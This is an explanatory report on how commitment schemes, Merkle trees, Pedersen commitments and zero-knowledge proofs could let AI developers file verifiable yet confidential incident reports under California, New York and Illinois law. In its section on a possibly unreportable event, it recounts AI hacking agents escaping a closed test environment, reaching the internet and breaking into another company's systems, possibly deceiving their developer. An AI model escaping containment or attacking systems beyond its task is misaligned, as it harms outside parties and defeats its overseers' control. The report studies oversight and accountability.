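# Commitment schemes and the dining cryptographers protocol in AI developers' reports to regulators

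## What AI developers must report, and why they hold back

A commitment scheme is a cryptographic method for fixing a hidden message so that its author cannot change it later. The author publishes a short value, the commitment, and later reveals the message, which anyone can then check against the commitment. The dining cryptographers protocol, which the American cryptographer David Chaum devised in the 1980s, lets one member of a group send a message to everyone without revealing which member sent it. Both are much older than today's AI industry, but they are relevant to it now because governments have begun to require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report dangerous events and to show that they follow safety rules. The companies have reasons, some of them good, to disclose as little as they can. For example, rivals could learn what a laboratory is building from a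 full account of what went wrong inside it.

### The reporting laws

Three American states have passed reporting laws for AI developers, all based on the same template. The laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They put the heaviest duties on the handful of developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

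California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually goes by its bill number, SB 53, and has applied since January 1, 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. These events count:

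- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm, a catastrophic risk being one of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control;
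- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report can be very short. The state's form has to cover the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

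SB 53 already protects these filings substantially. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish, provided they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. Because the law covers so few companies, a total may still identify one of them.

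New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law. Illinois followed on July 6. Both states define a critical safety incident exactly as California does and exempt the reports from disclosure, but they differ on timing and on who checks.

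| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| If life is at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to |
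| First anonymized state report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main novelty in the Illinois law is its audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as a significant step beyond the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The state receives a redacted report, so it in effect relies on the auditor's conclusions without seeing the developer's secrets.

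In Europe, reporting duties come from the EU AI Act. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point to Article 73, which will require companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. Article 73 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 55 matters more for the developers discussed here, because it requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

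At the federal level, the United States relies on promises from AI developers instead of a statute. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for all AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported. By early December, the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They face no fine for missing those dates. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,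 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

### A serious event that may not be reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a public platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and one of the models was unreleased. As far as anyone could tell, no human had told the agents to attack an outside company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. METR, an outside evaluation group, has since investigated.

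Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this break-in arguably does not meet the shared definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause about deception could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but they may simply have used every means they had to finish the task, and the public accounts did not establish whether they tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, since the company designed its test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting and did not plan to provoke an attack on a real firm. The hardest element to meet is the last, that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any gain in a model's ability raises the risk a little, and this break-in was far from causing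 mass casualties.

All of these points are arguable, and Arnold and Llerena allow that a court might find every element satisfied. Their more basic complaint, which is hard to answer, is that a developer must decide whether an event shows deception and heightened risk before it has to report it, but outsiders need the report to judge that for themselves.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered the incident and that State Senator Scott Wiener considered this a mistake. OpenAI had called in August for the state to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and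 oversight. The law's definition may well widen. Until it does, the cryptography in the rest of this discussion could protect a report of such an incident only if someone chose to file one.

### Why companies hold back

If OpenAI had owed the state a report, the date and a plain statement of what happened would have told it little that it could not read in the press. Arnold and Llerena list what an investigator would want to know: how strong the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the models differed from public versions, how long the company took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and when testing would resume. The list is sensible, but a competitor would like to know much the same things about an unreleased model, and a plaintiff's lawyer would like to know them to judge how careful the company had been.

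The exemptions from public records laws address only part of this worry. Officials still read the report, and in all three states they may share it with other parts of government. In California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, while in New York they can choose whether to consider it. The exemptions do little to reassure a developer that fears a leak, a subpoena or an official who later joins a rival, because they bind only the agency's records office.

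Developers also hold back because they fear punishment. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and separated two aims: learning from accidents and holding someone responsible for them. Few reporting systems manage both, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Aviation deals with this partly by offering many channels, and the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary programs for pilots, controllers, technicians and others. Wei and Heim also distinguish open reporting, confidential reporting (the agency knows who is reporting but the public does not) and anonymous reporting. The state AI laws use confidential reporting. An anonymous channel would have to be in addition to the mandatory one, since an agency cannot enforce a deadline against a company it cannot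 identify.

Badly designed reporting rules can give companies even more reason to hold back. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must hand over its risk assessments but no rule sets out how thorough they must be, it has an incentive to assess less. They add that where reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggest, among other remedies, letting companies anonymize and aggregate their reports, which the cryptographic proposals could help them do.

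### Four goals that are easy to confuse

People who propose "secure" or "private" reporting may have any of four things in mind, and the tools for them are different.

A developer whose model has escaped a test environment may want to keep the content of its report secret, such as how it built the environment. Or it may want to keep only the source secret, and not mind who reads the report as long as nobody learns which company wrote it. The regulator wants the company's incident log to be unalterable, so that nobody can edit it to look better once a lawsuit begins. It also wants the log to be true, meaning that it describes what happened and leaves out nothing important.

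A commitment scheme lets a developer keep content secret until it chooses to reveal it, while fixing the record from the moment of publication. This would clearly be useful under SB 53, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the version a developer produces in the fourth year is the original. If the developer had published a commitment to the full version alongside the redacted one, outsiders could detect a later edit.

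The dining cryptographers protocol hides which company sent a message, but everyone in the group can read the message. If the text mentions a product or a style of testing that only one firm uses, readers can identify the sender despite the protocol.

Neither tool ensures that a record is true. A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one, and can send a false report with less fear if it is anonymous. The state laws rely on older methods to keep reports truthful. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who come forward, and Illinois also relies on the auditor. Anonymity weakens the ban on false statements because an attorney general cannot fine an unknown author.

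### Hashes, signatures and the people who use them

Most of the schemes in this field rest on two ordinary tools. One is the hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and trying at random would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A regulator that holds only the hash of a log can therefore check later whether the company has handed over exactly the same log.

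A hash alone is a poor way to hide a message that is easy to guess. If a company's monthly report could only read "incident" or "no incident", anyone could hash both phrases and see which result matched the company's. Commitment schemes prevent this by mixing a random number into the message before hashing it.

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. A company that signs its incident report cannot plausibly claim later that it sent something else. The signature does not hide the report's text, and an ordinary signature also reveals which company signed it.

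Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure against a specified kind of participant. An honest participant follows the rules and doesn't try to learn more than it should. An honest-but-curious participant also follows the rules, but studies everything it receives to work out other people's secrets. A malicious participant may do anything, including sending false values, quitting halfway or conspiring with others. A covert participant will cheat if it expects to gain, but not if it is likely enough to be caught. A self-interested participant, a notion from economics, does whatever benefits it most, which might be to follow the protocol, cheat or never join.

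It seems safest to assume that rival AI developers are at least honest but curious, since any developer would like to know about a competitor's accident. A large firm with lawyers and a reputation to lose may behave much like the covert participant. Under the self-interested model, a firm might not take part at all, whereas a proof about the protocol usually assumes that it does. The regulator also calls for caution, because its staff may follow the rules and still read more than they need. Even a proof against malicious participants concerns only what happens to data once they enter the protocol. A participant can still enter false data, and the proof does not count that as a breach.

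Proposals for using these tools fall into three groups. The first would have developers commit to their records and then prove compliance without revealing them. The second would have developers pool their reports anonymously, so that regulators and rivals can learn from an accident without learning whose it was. The third would replace most of the cryptography with a trusted intermediary, such as an auditor, an agency or a protected piece of hardware, that sees the secrets and reports only its conclusions. Supporters of the three disagree about whether the records are true to begin with, whether rival firms would follow the protocol when they might gain more by cheating or abstaining, and whether reports can stay anonymous when only a handful of developers could have sent them.

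## How a developer can fix a record now and reveal it later

To commit to a message, a developer puts it through a public formula together with a fresh random number and publishes the result. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the message and the number, and anyone can rerun the formula to check that the result matches. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes two properties that make this useful: the commitment reveals nothing about the message (hiding), and its author cannot open it to a different message (binding). In one of the paper's examples, an AI company publicly commits to facts about its model, such as its training data, and opens the commitment when a regulator asks.

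Hiding protects the developer from the regulator and from rivals. Binding protects everyone else from the developer.

### Why no scheme is perfect on both counts

No commitment scheme can guarantee both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible random number.

No commitment scheme can be both binding and hiding if the developer and the reader both have unlimited computing power. Suppose a developer publishes a commitment to the message "no incident". If some random number would open that same commitment to "incident", the developer can find it by trying them all and then open the commitment to whichever message it prefers, so the scheme is not binding. If no such number exists, a reader can try every random number together with "incident", see that none produces the published value, and conclude that the message was "no incident", so the scheme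 is not hiding.

Tolerating a tiny chance of failure doesn't help, because much the same argument applies. A third party, such as a notary who keeps the document in a safe, would help, but both sides would have to trust the notary. Without a third party, the designer of a scheme can make at most one of the properties unconditional. The other has to rest on a hardness assumption, the belief that some calculation would take far too long for anyone to finish. The choice of which property to make unconditional matters mainly if that belief turns out to be wrong.

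### Committing with a hash

The simplest scheme uses a hash function such as SHA-256. The developer picks a random 256-bit number, writes it in front of the message, hashes the two together and publishes the result.

Without the random number, readers could guess much more than a yes-or-no answer. For example, a report might give only the date, which of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident occurred, and whether the company was using the model internally. There are 365 × 4 × 2 = 2,920 possible versions of that report in a year, and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the one that matches. With the random number included, a guesser would also have to try up to 2^256 random numbers for each version.

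Small mistakes with the random number can undo the scheme. If a developer reuses the number every month, two months with the same answer produce the same commitment, and opening one month's commitment reveals the number, so readers can test guesses for the other months. The number's length must also be fixed in advance. Otherwise a developer could hash the digits 712 and later claim either that the random number was 71 and it had 2 incidents, or that the random number was 7 and it had 12. A developer that loses the number can't open its commitment. A regulator can't tell this from a refusal, so a law that relied on commitments would have to penalize both.

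### Adding up hidden numbers

A regulator that holds one hash from each of several developers cannot combine them into a commitment to the total number of incidents. The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a scheme in 1991 that produces commitments the regulator can combine in this way.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, the modulus. The powers of 4 take only 11 values (4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6, 1) before they repeat, and these values form a set called a subgroup of order 11. Two numbers from this set, g = 4 and h = 9, are public. To commit to a count m, a lab picks a random number r and publishes the remainder of g^m × h^r.

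- Lab A had 3 incidents and picks r = 5. Since 4^3 leaves 18 and 9^5 leaves 8, it multiplies 18 × 8 = 144, which leaves 6. It publishes 6.
- Lab B had 2 incidents and picks r = 3. Both 4^2 and 9^3 leave 16, and 16 × 16 = 256 leaves 3. It publishes 3.
- The regulator multiplies the two commitments and gets 6 × 3 = 18.

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so 18 is a commitment to 3 + 2 = 5 incidents with the random number 5 + 3 = 8. Computing that commitment directly also gives 18, because 4^5 leaves 12, 9^8 leaves 13, and 12 × 13 = 156 leaves 18.

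From this opening, an outsider learns that the two labs had five incidents in total, but not how many each had. Lab A can subtract its own 3 and see that lab B had 2. In a larger group, all the members but one could pool their counts and work out the last member's count in the same way. If the total were zero, even an outsider would know that every member had zero incidents.

The labs also have to add up their random numbers without showing them to anyone. A reader who learned that lab B used 3 could divide out 9^3 and test the few plausible counts. The labs can add the numbers using secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A dishonest lab could still commit to a count of 10, which has the same effect as −1 in a subgroup of order 11 and would lower the total by one. Real systems therefore require each participant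 to prove that its hidden count lies within a sensible range.

Pedersen's scheme hides the count perfectly. Lab A's commitment of 6 also opens to zero incidents with r = 4, to one with r = 8 and to two with r = 1. Every count from 0 to 10 has exactly one random number that fits, so even a reader with unlimited computing power could not work out lab A's count from the commitment alone.

The impossibility argument implies that binding must then depend on a hardness assumption. Lab A could claim zero incidents if it found the random number 4, which it could calculate if it knew that 9 is 4^8. Conversely, anyone with two different openings of the same commitment can work out the exponent 8. Here the counts differ by 3 − 0 = 3 and the random numbers by 4 − 5 = −1. Dividing gives −3, which equals 8 when the numbers wrap around at 11. Cheating is therefore exactly as hard as finding the exponent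 that turns g into h, known as the discrete logarithm problem.

With a modulus of 23, this takes a few seconds on paper. Real systems use a modulus of more than 600 digits or an elliptic curve, a different kind of group in which about 2^256 elements were long thought to give enough security. The participants must also generate h by a public procedure, such as hashing an agreed phrase. If one lab chose h, it could pick a power of g whose exponent it knew and then open its commitments to any value it liked.

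### Committing to a whole log

A safety log may have thousands of entries, of which a regulator needs to see one. A Merkle tree, which the American computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, lets the developer prove that entry without revealing the rest of the log. With a single hash of the whole file, the developer would have to reveal the whole file. To build the tree, the developer hashes each entry separately, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the developer to every entry. To prove one entry, the developer supplies the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. For a log of a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The developer has to hash each entry together with its own random number, because a proof for one entry exposes the hash of the entry next to it. Without the random number, a reader could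 try to guess that neighboring entry and check each guess against the hash.

Hash chains protect the order of entries. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters or removes an old entry changes every later hash. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described timestamps of this kind in 1991. A developer that keeps its own chain can quietly rebuild it from any point, and a developer that sends its latest hash privately can send one version to the regulator and another to its auditor. Publishing the hash where everyone can see the same value prevents both. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, later did this by printing a hash every week among the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*.

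The two structures work well together, with a Merkle tree for each day's entries and a chain that links the daily roots. Suppose that a lab keeps its safety log this way:

1. On March 3 the lab writes eight entries. Entry 6 records that an agent in a closed test reached an outside server. The lab adds a fresh random number to each entry and hashes it.
2. That night it hashes the results in pairs up to the root, attaches the previous day's root, signs both and posts them on a public register. Outsiders learn only that the log exists.
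3. In July one of the lab's agents attacks another company. The regulator asks whether anything similar had happened before, which is among the questions that Arnold and Llerena expected an investigator to ask.
4. The lab sends the text of entry 6, its random number and three hashes: the hash of entry 5, the hash that covers entries 7 and 8, and the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.
5. The regulator hashes entry 6 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. It compares the final value with the root from March 3.

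If the values match, the lab wrote that entry in exactly those words no later than the night of March 3. The regulator learns nothing about the contents of the other seven entries. It also has no evidence of when the lab first knew, because a commitment proves only the latest date a record could have been written. This limits the check's usefulness under laws whose deadlines run from discovery or from a reasonable belief. The check also cannot detect entries that were false when the lab wrote them, or entries the lab left out.

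The same method would suit the redacted documents that SB 53 allows. A developer could treat each paragraph as an entry in a tree and print a hash in place of each paragraph it removed. Readers could confirm that the visible paragraphs and the hashes together produce the published root. If a court later ordered the developer to disclose a removed paragraph, the court could check it against the printed hash without seeing the others. In Illinois, the auditor who reads the full version on the company's premises could run the same check without taking a copy away. None of the three state laws requires this, though it would cost a developer almost nothing.

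### Treaties, courts and algorithms

Lawyers have met this problem in other settings. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) use the term "verification dilemma" for cases where someone who wants to prove one fact must either reveal far more than that fact or forgo the benefit of proving it. Their first example is TargetSmart, a company that supplies data to Democratic campaigns. During talks about a deal, an investment firm called GHP asked for sensitive information, and TargetSmart handed over its code and client details under a nondisclosure agreement. According to TargetSmart's lawsuit, GHP represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to that competitor.

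Bamberger and colleagues point out that a nondisclosure agreement does not prevent a leak. It only lets the victim seek damages afterward, and these are hard to prove. The confidentiality rules in the state AI laws have the same weakness, since they too rely on people who have already seen the secret. The article proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else. Such proofs often refer to data that the prover has already committed to. The article applies the idea to four areas of law but does not build a system, so it is better evidence that the problem is common than that zero-knowledge proofs solve it.

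The closest parallel to a sealed safety log comes from arms control. A state that agrees to disarm must declare its weapons and sites, but a complete list on the first day would also give its enemies a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a declaration that the state completes and commits to at the outset, then reveals piece by piece as talks advance. The paper applies this design to a possible denuclearization of North Korea. Inspectors would visit sites as the state revealed them and compare what they found with the declaration. The state could not change the rest of its list after seeing how the first inspections went.

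This design is for a negotiation that has not happened, and it has not been tried with a real government. It also relies on inspectors to establish that the declaration is correct and complete. A missile site stays in place, so inspectors can visit it. A safety incident inside an AI company may leave no trace except in the company's own files, so there would be less outside evidence to support the commitment.

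*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a working system that applies commitments to surveillance orders in American courts. Judges seal these orders so that suspects do not find out about them, but this also leaves the public with little idea how often the government uses the power or whether anyone abuses it. Judges, law enforcement agencies and the companies that receive the orders publish commitments to what they did. They prove that their actions are consistent without opening the commitments, and the judges jointly compute national statistics without revealing individual cases.

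In tests, the cryptography ran efficiently at the scale of the whole federal judiciary. There are far more federal judges than frontier AI developers, so computing demands are unlikely to prevent a similar scheme for incident counts. The tests measured performance and could not show whether busy judges would file their commitments on time. A surveillance order also leaves records with a judge, an agency and a company, so a false entry by one would conflict with the others' records. AI regulators mostly lack this check. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own records, but if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, only OpenAI would have had any.

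Commitments can fix a rule as well as a record. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that government agencies that make decisions by computer, for example in a visa lottery, publish a commitment to their program beforehand and later prove that each decision came from it. The public could then rule out "the arbitrary whim of a decisionmaker" (quoted in Bamberger and colleagues) without learning how to game the system. The article does not report a trial at an agency, but AI developers could easily borrow the idea. Before testing a new model, a company could commit to the score at which it would delay release. It could not move the threshold after seeing the result, and rivals would not learn what it was testing for.

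### If the mathematics gives way

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. How hard that problem is remains an open question. In Pedersen's scheme, for example, the calculation with two openings proves that a cheat must be able to find a discrete logarithm, but the belief that this is hard rests on decades of failed attempts.

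Researchers now use AI models in those attempts too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Claude to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also used it to find a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

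Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Even so, they moved up their own adoption of those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies had said on December 2 that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

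Engineers disagree about what has broken. The NSA advised operators of sensitive systems to list the algorithms they use and to look in particular for ones it has not approved. Its examples include pairing-based cryptography, a family of methods built on special curves, and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. Both are larger than the widely used 256-bit curves. The agency did not single out RSA, an older method. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less confident because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack.

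On December 6, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that privacy apps use, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026). The foundation urged users of one of these apps, Tornado Cash, to withdraw their funds, but considered the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. Tornado Cash is closely related to the schemes described here. It stores commitments to deposits in a Merkle tree, and users withdraw money by proving, with pairing-based cryptography, that one of the deposits is theirs. The warning gives some support to Valsorda's reading but doesn't settle the question, because pairing-friendly curves have extra structure that an attacker may be able to exploit while ordinary curves of the same size remain secure.

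This dispute matters for AI reporting because most modern systems that use Pedersen commitments run on curves of about 256 bits. If Valsorda is right, someone with the new methods might be able to do with real parameters what anyone can do with the number 23. The committed counts would stay secret, because each commitment still has an opening for every possible count. But a developer could open any commitment it had not yet opened, including one from years earlier, to a different count.

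The damage would be different if the designer had made binding unconditional. In an ElGamal commitment, named after the cryptographer Taher Elgamal, lab A would publish the remainder of 4^r next to its Pedersen value, posting 12 and 6. Only r = 5 gives 12, so the pair has a single opening, and the lab can't change its count with any amount of computing power. However, anyone who can find discrete logarithms can recover the 5, divide out its contribution and read the count of 3. The commitments are public, so a rival could save them all today and open them once it has a way to find discrete logarithms. Valsorda repeats the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this reason.

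Hash functions tend to fail more gradually. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A dishonest developer could use such a method to create two records with the same hash, publish that hash and choose later which record to reveal. The developer could not use it to find a substitute for a record it had already committed to honestly, which is much harder. Old commitments would therefore stay binding for some time after new ones became unsafe.

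| Scheme | If its assumption fails, are old secrets safe? | If its assumption fails, are old records still fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen | Yes, permanently | No |
| ElGamal | No | Yes, permanently |
| Hash with a long random number | Very probably | Yes, unless the attack goes well beyond finding matching pairs |

The random number in a hash commitment should be longer than the hash itself, for example 512 bits for SHA-256. If the function mixes its input well, every possible message then has an enormous number of random numbers that produce the same commitment, so even an attacker who could run the function backward would not know which message was the real one. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali, 1996) gives a slightly more elaborate construction whose hiding does not depend on how well the hash mixes.

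No public evidence suggests that the December findings affect SHA-256. The specific algorithms on the NSA's list are all public-key algorithms, not hash functions. NIST still trusts SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard built from hash functions, and some versions of it use SHA-256. This is only partly reassuring, because SLH-DSA would remain secure if someone found two inputs with the same hash, but a commitment might no longer be binding.

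For a safety log, then, a Merkle tree with long random numbers looks like the better choice, and Pedersen's scheme is worth its extra risk only where a regulator needs totals. A developer that uses Pedersen can limit the risk by also publishing a hash commitment to the same count, made with a separate random number, and agreeing to open both together. It would then have to break both schemes to change the count. Switching to a post-quantum replacement for Pedersen will take longer. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which set out NIST's plan in October, covers digital signatures and the methods by which computers agree on keys, but not commitment schemes. Researchers have built additive commitments from lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, but a regulator would have no federal standard for them to adopt.

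Renewal also helps with records that must last for years. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, so a commitment made in January 2027 has to hold until January 2032. If the scheme begins to look weak, the developer can use a stronger one to commit to both the old message and its old random number. This binds the developer again, as long as it could not yet cheat under the old scheme on the day of the renewal.

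Outsiders may not know when that day has passed. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have announced that they hold the unpublished methods, and both would be among the developers filing reports. If those methods work against 256-bit curves at a cost the companies can afford, a Pedersen commitment on such a curve would bind their competitors but not them.

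## Proving that a hidden model or training run meets a rule

A developer that opens a commitment has to show the regulator at least one log entry in full, even with a Merkle tree. To convince the regulator that a model or training run meets a rule without showing any of the hidden data, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that AI rules increasingly single out powerful models by the computing power used to train them, yet governments have only the developer's word for that figure. Arms control suggests that this reliance on the developer's word will not last. Inspectors check compliance with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification regime since it took effect in 1975. The paper argues that tools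 for checking AI must exist before governments start negotiating, or they will have nothing to base an agreement on.

The usual alternative to such a proof is inspection, which can do harm even if everyone behaves well. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fraud detection models, which are obvious candidates for regulation but work only as long as fraudsters don't know how they decide. Inspection can also miss deception. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

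With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would never hand over the secret, so nobody could leak it. Anyone, including rivals and the public, could check the proof without trusting an auditor or a chip maker. For some rules, this is better than disclosure for both the developer and the regulator. But many safety rules are not of that kind, and a valid proof can still mislead a regulator who asked for the wrong one.

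### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A small example uses the same arithmetic as Pedersen's scheme, with remainders after division by 23 and exponents that wrap around at 11. A lab's private key is 5, and its public key is the remainder of 9^5, which is 8. The regulator knows the public key and wants to be sure it is dealing with the holder of the private key, but the lab does not want to reveal the private key.

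1. The lab picks a random number, 3, and sends 9^3, which leaves 16.
2. The regulator picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 2.
3. The lab multiplies its key by the challenge and adds its random number. This gives 5 × 2 + 3 = 13, which wraps around to 2, and the lab sends the 2.
4. The regulator raises 9 to the lab's answer, and 9^2 leaves 12. It also multiplies the lab's first number by the public key raised to the challenge. This gives 16 × 8^2 = 1,024, which leaves 12 too, so the regulator accepts.

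Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier. A lab that knows the key always passes, because both results in the last step equal 9 raised to the power 3 + 2 × 5.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover almost never convinces the verifier. An impostor can guess one challenge in advance and prepare for it, but can't prepare for two. Anyone who could answer two challenges after sending the same first number could compute the private key by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges. An impostor who doesn't know the key therefore passes one time in 11. With numbers of realistic size, the chance is negligible.

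Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Here the regulator learns nothing about the key, because it could have written the whole exchange by itself. It could choose the challenge 2 and the answer 2, then work backward to find that a first number of 16 makes the check succeed.

The regulator can make up the exchange only because it picks the challenge before the first number. A lab that knew the challenge in advance could do the same and pass without the key, so the lab must commit to its first number before it sees the challenge. In practice, the prover usually computes the challenge by hashing its first message. It can't predict the hash before it chooses the message, and the proof becomes a single file that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

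### From a private key to a language model

To prove something about a language model, a developer rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. For steps that don't fit this form, such as exponentials, the developer uses a table of permitted input-output pairs and proves that every pair used in the calculation is in the table.

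Most of the calculation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, and a verifier can check such a product without redoing it. Suppose a lab claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Computing the product by the ordinary method takes 10^12 multiplications. With Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random column, multiplies B by it, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the same column. That takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, and a wrong C almost never passes. Most provers for large models use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds of challenge and answer. It also works when the matrices are hidden.

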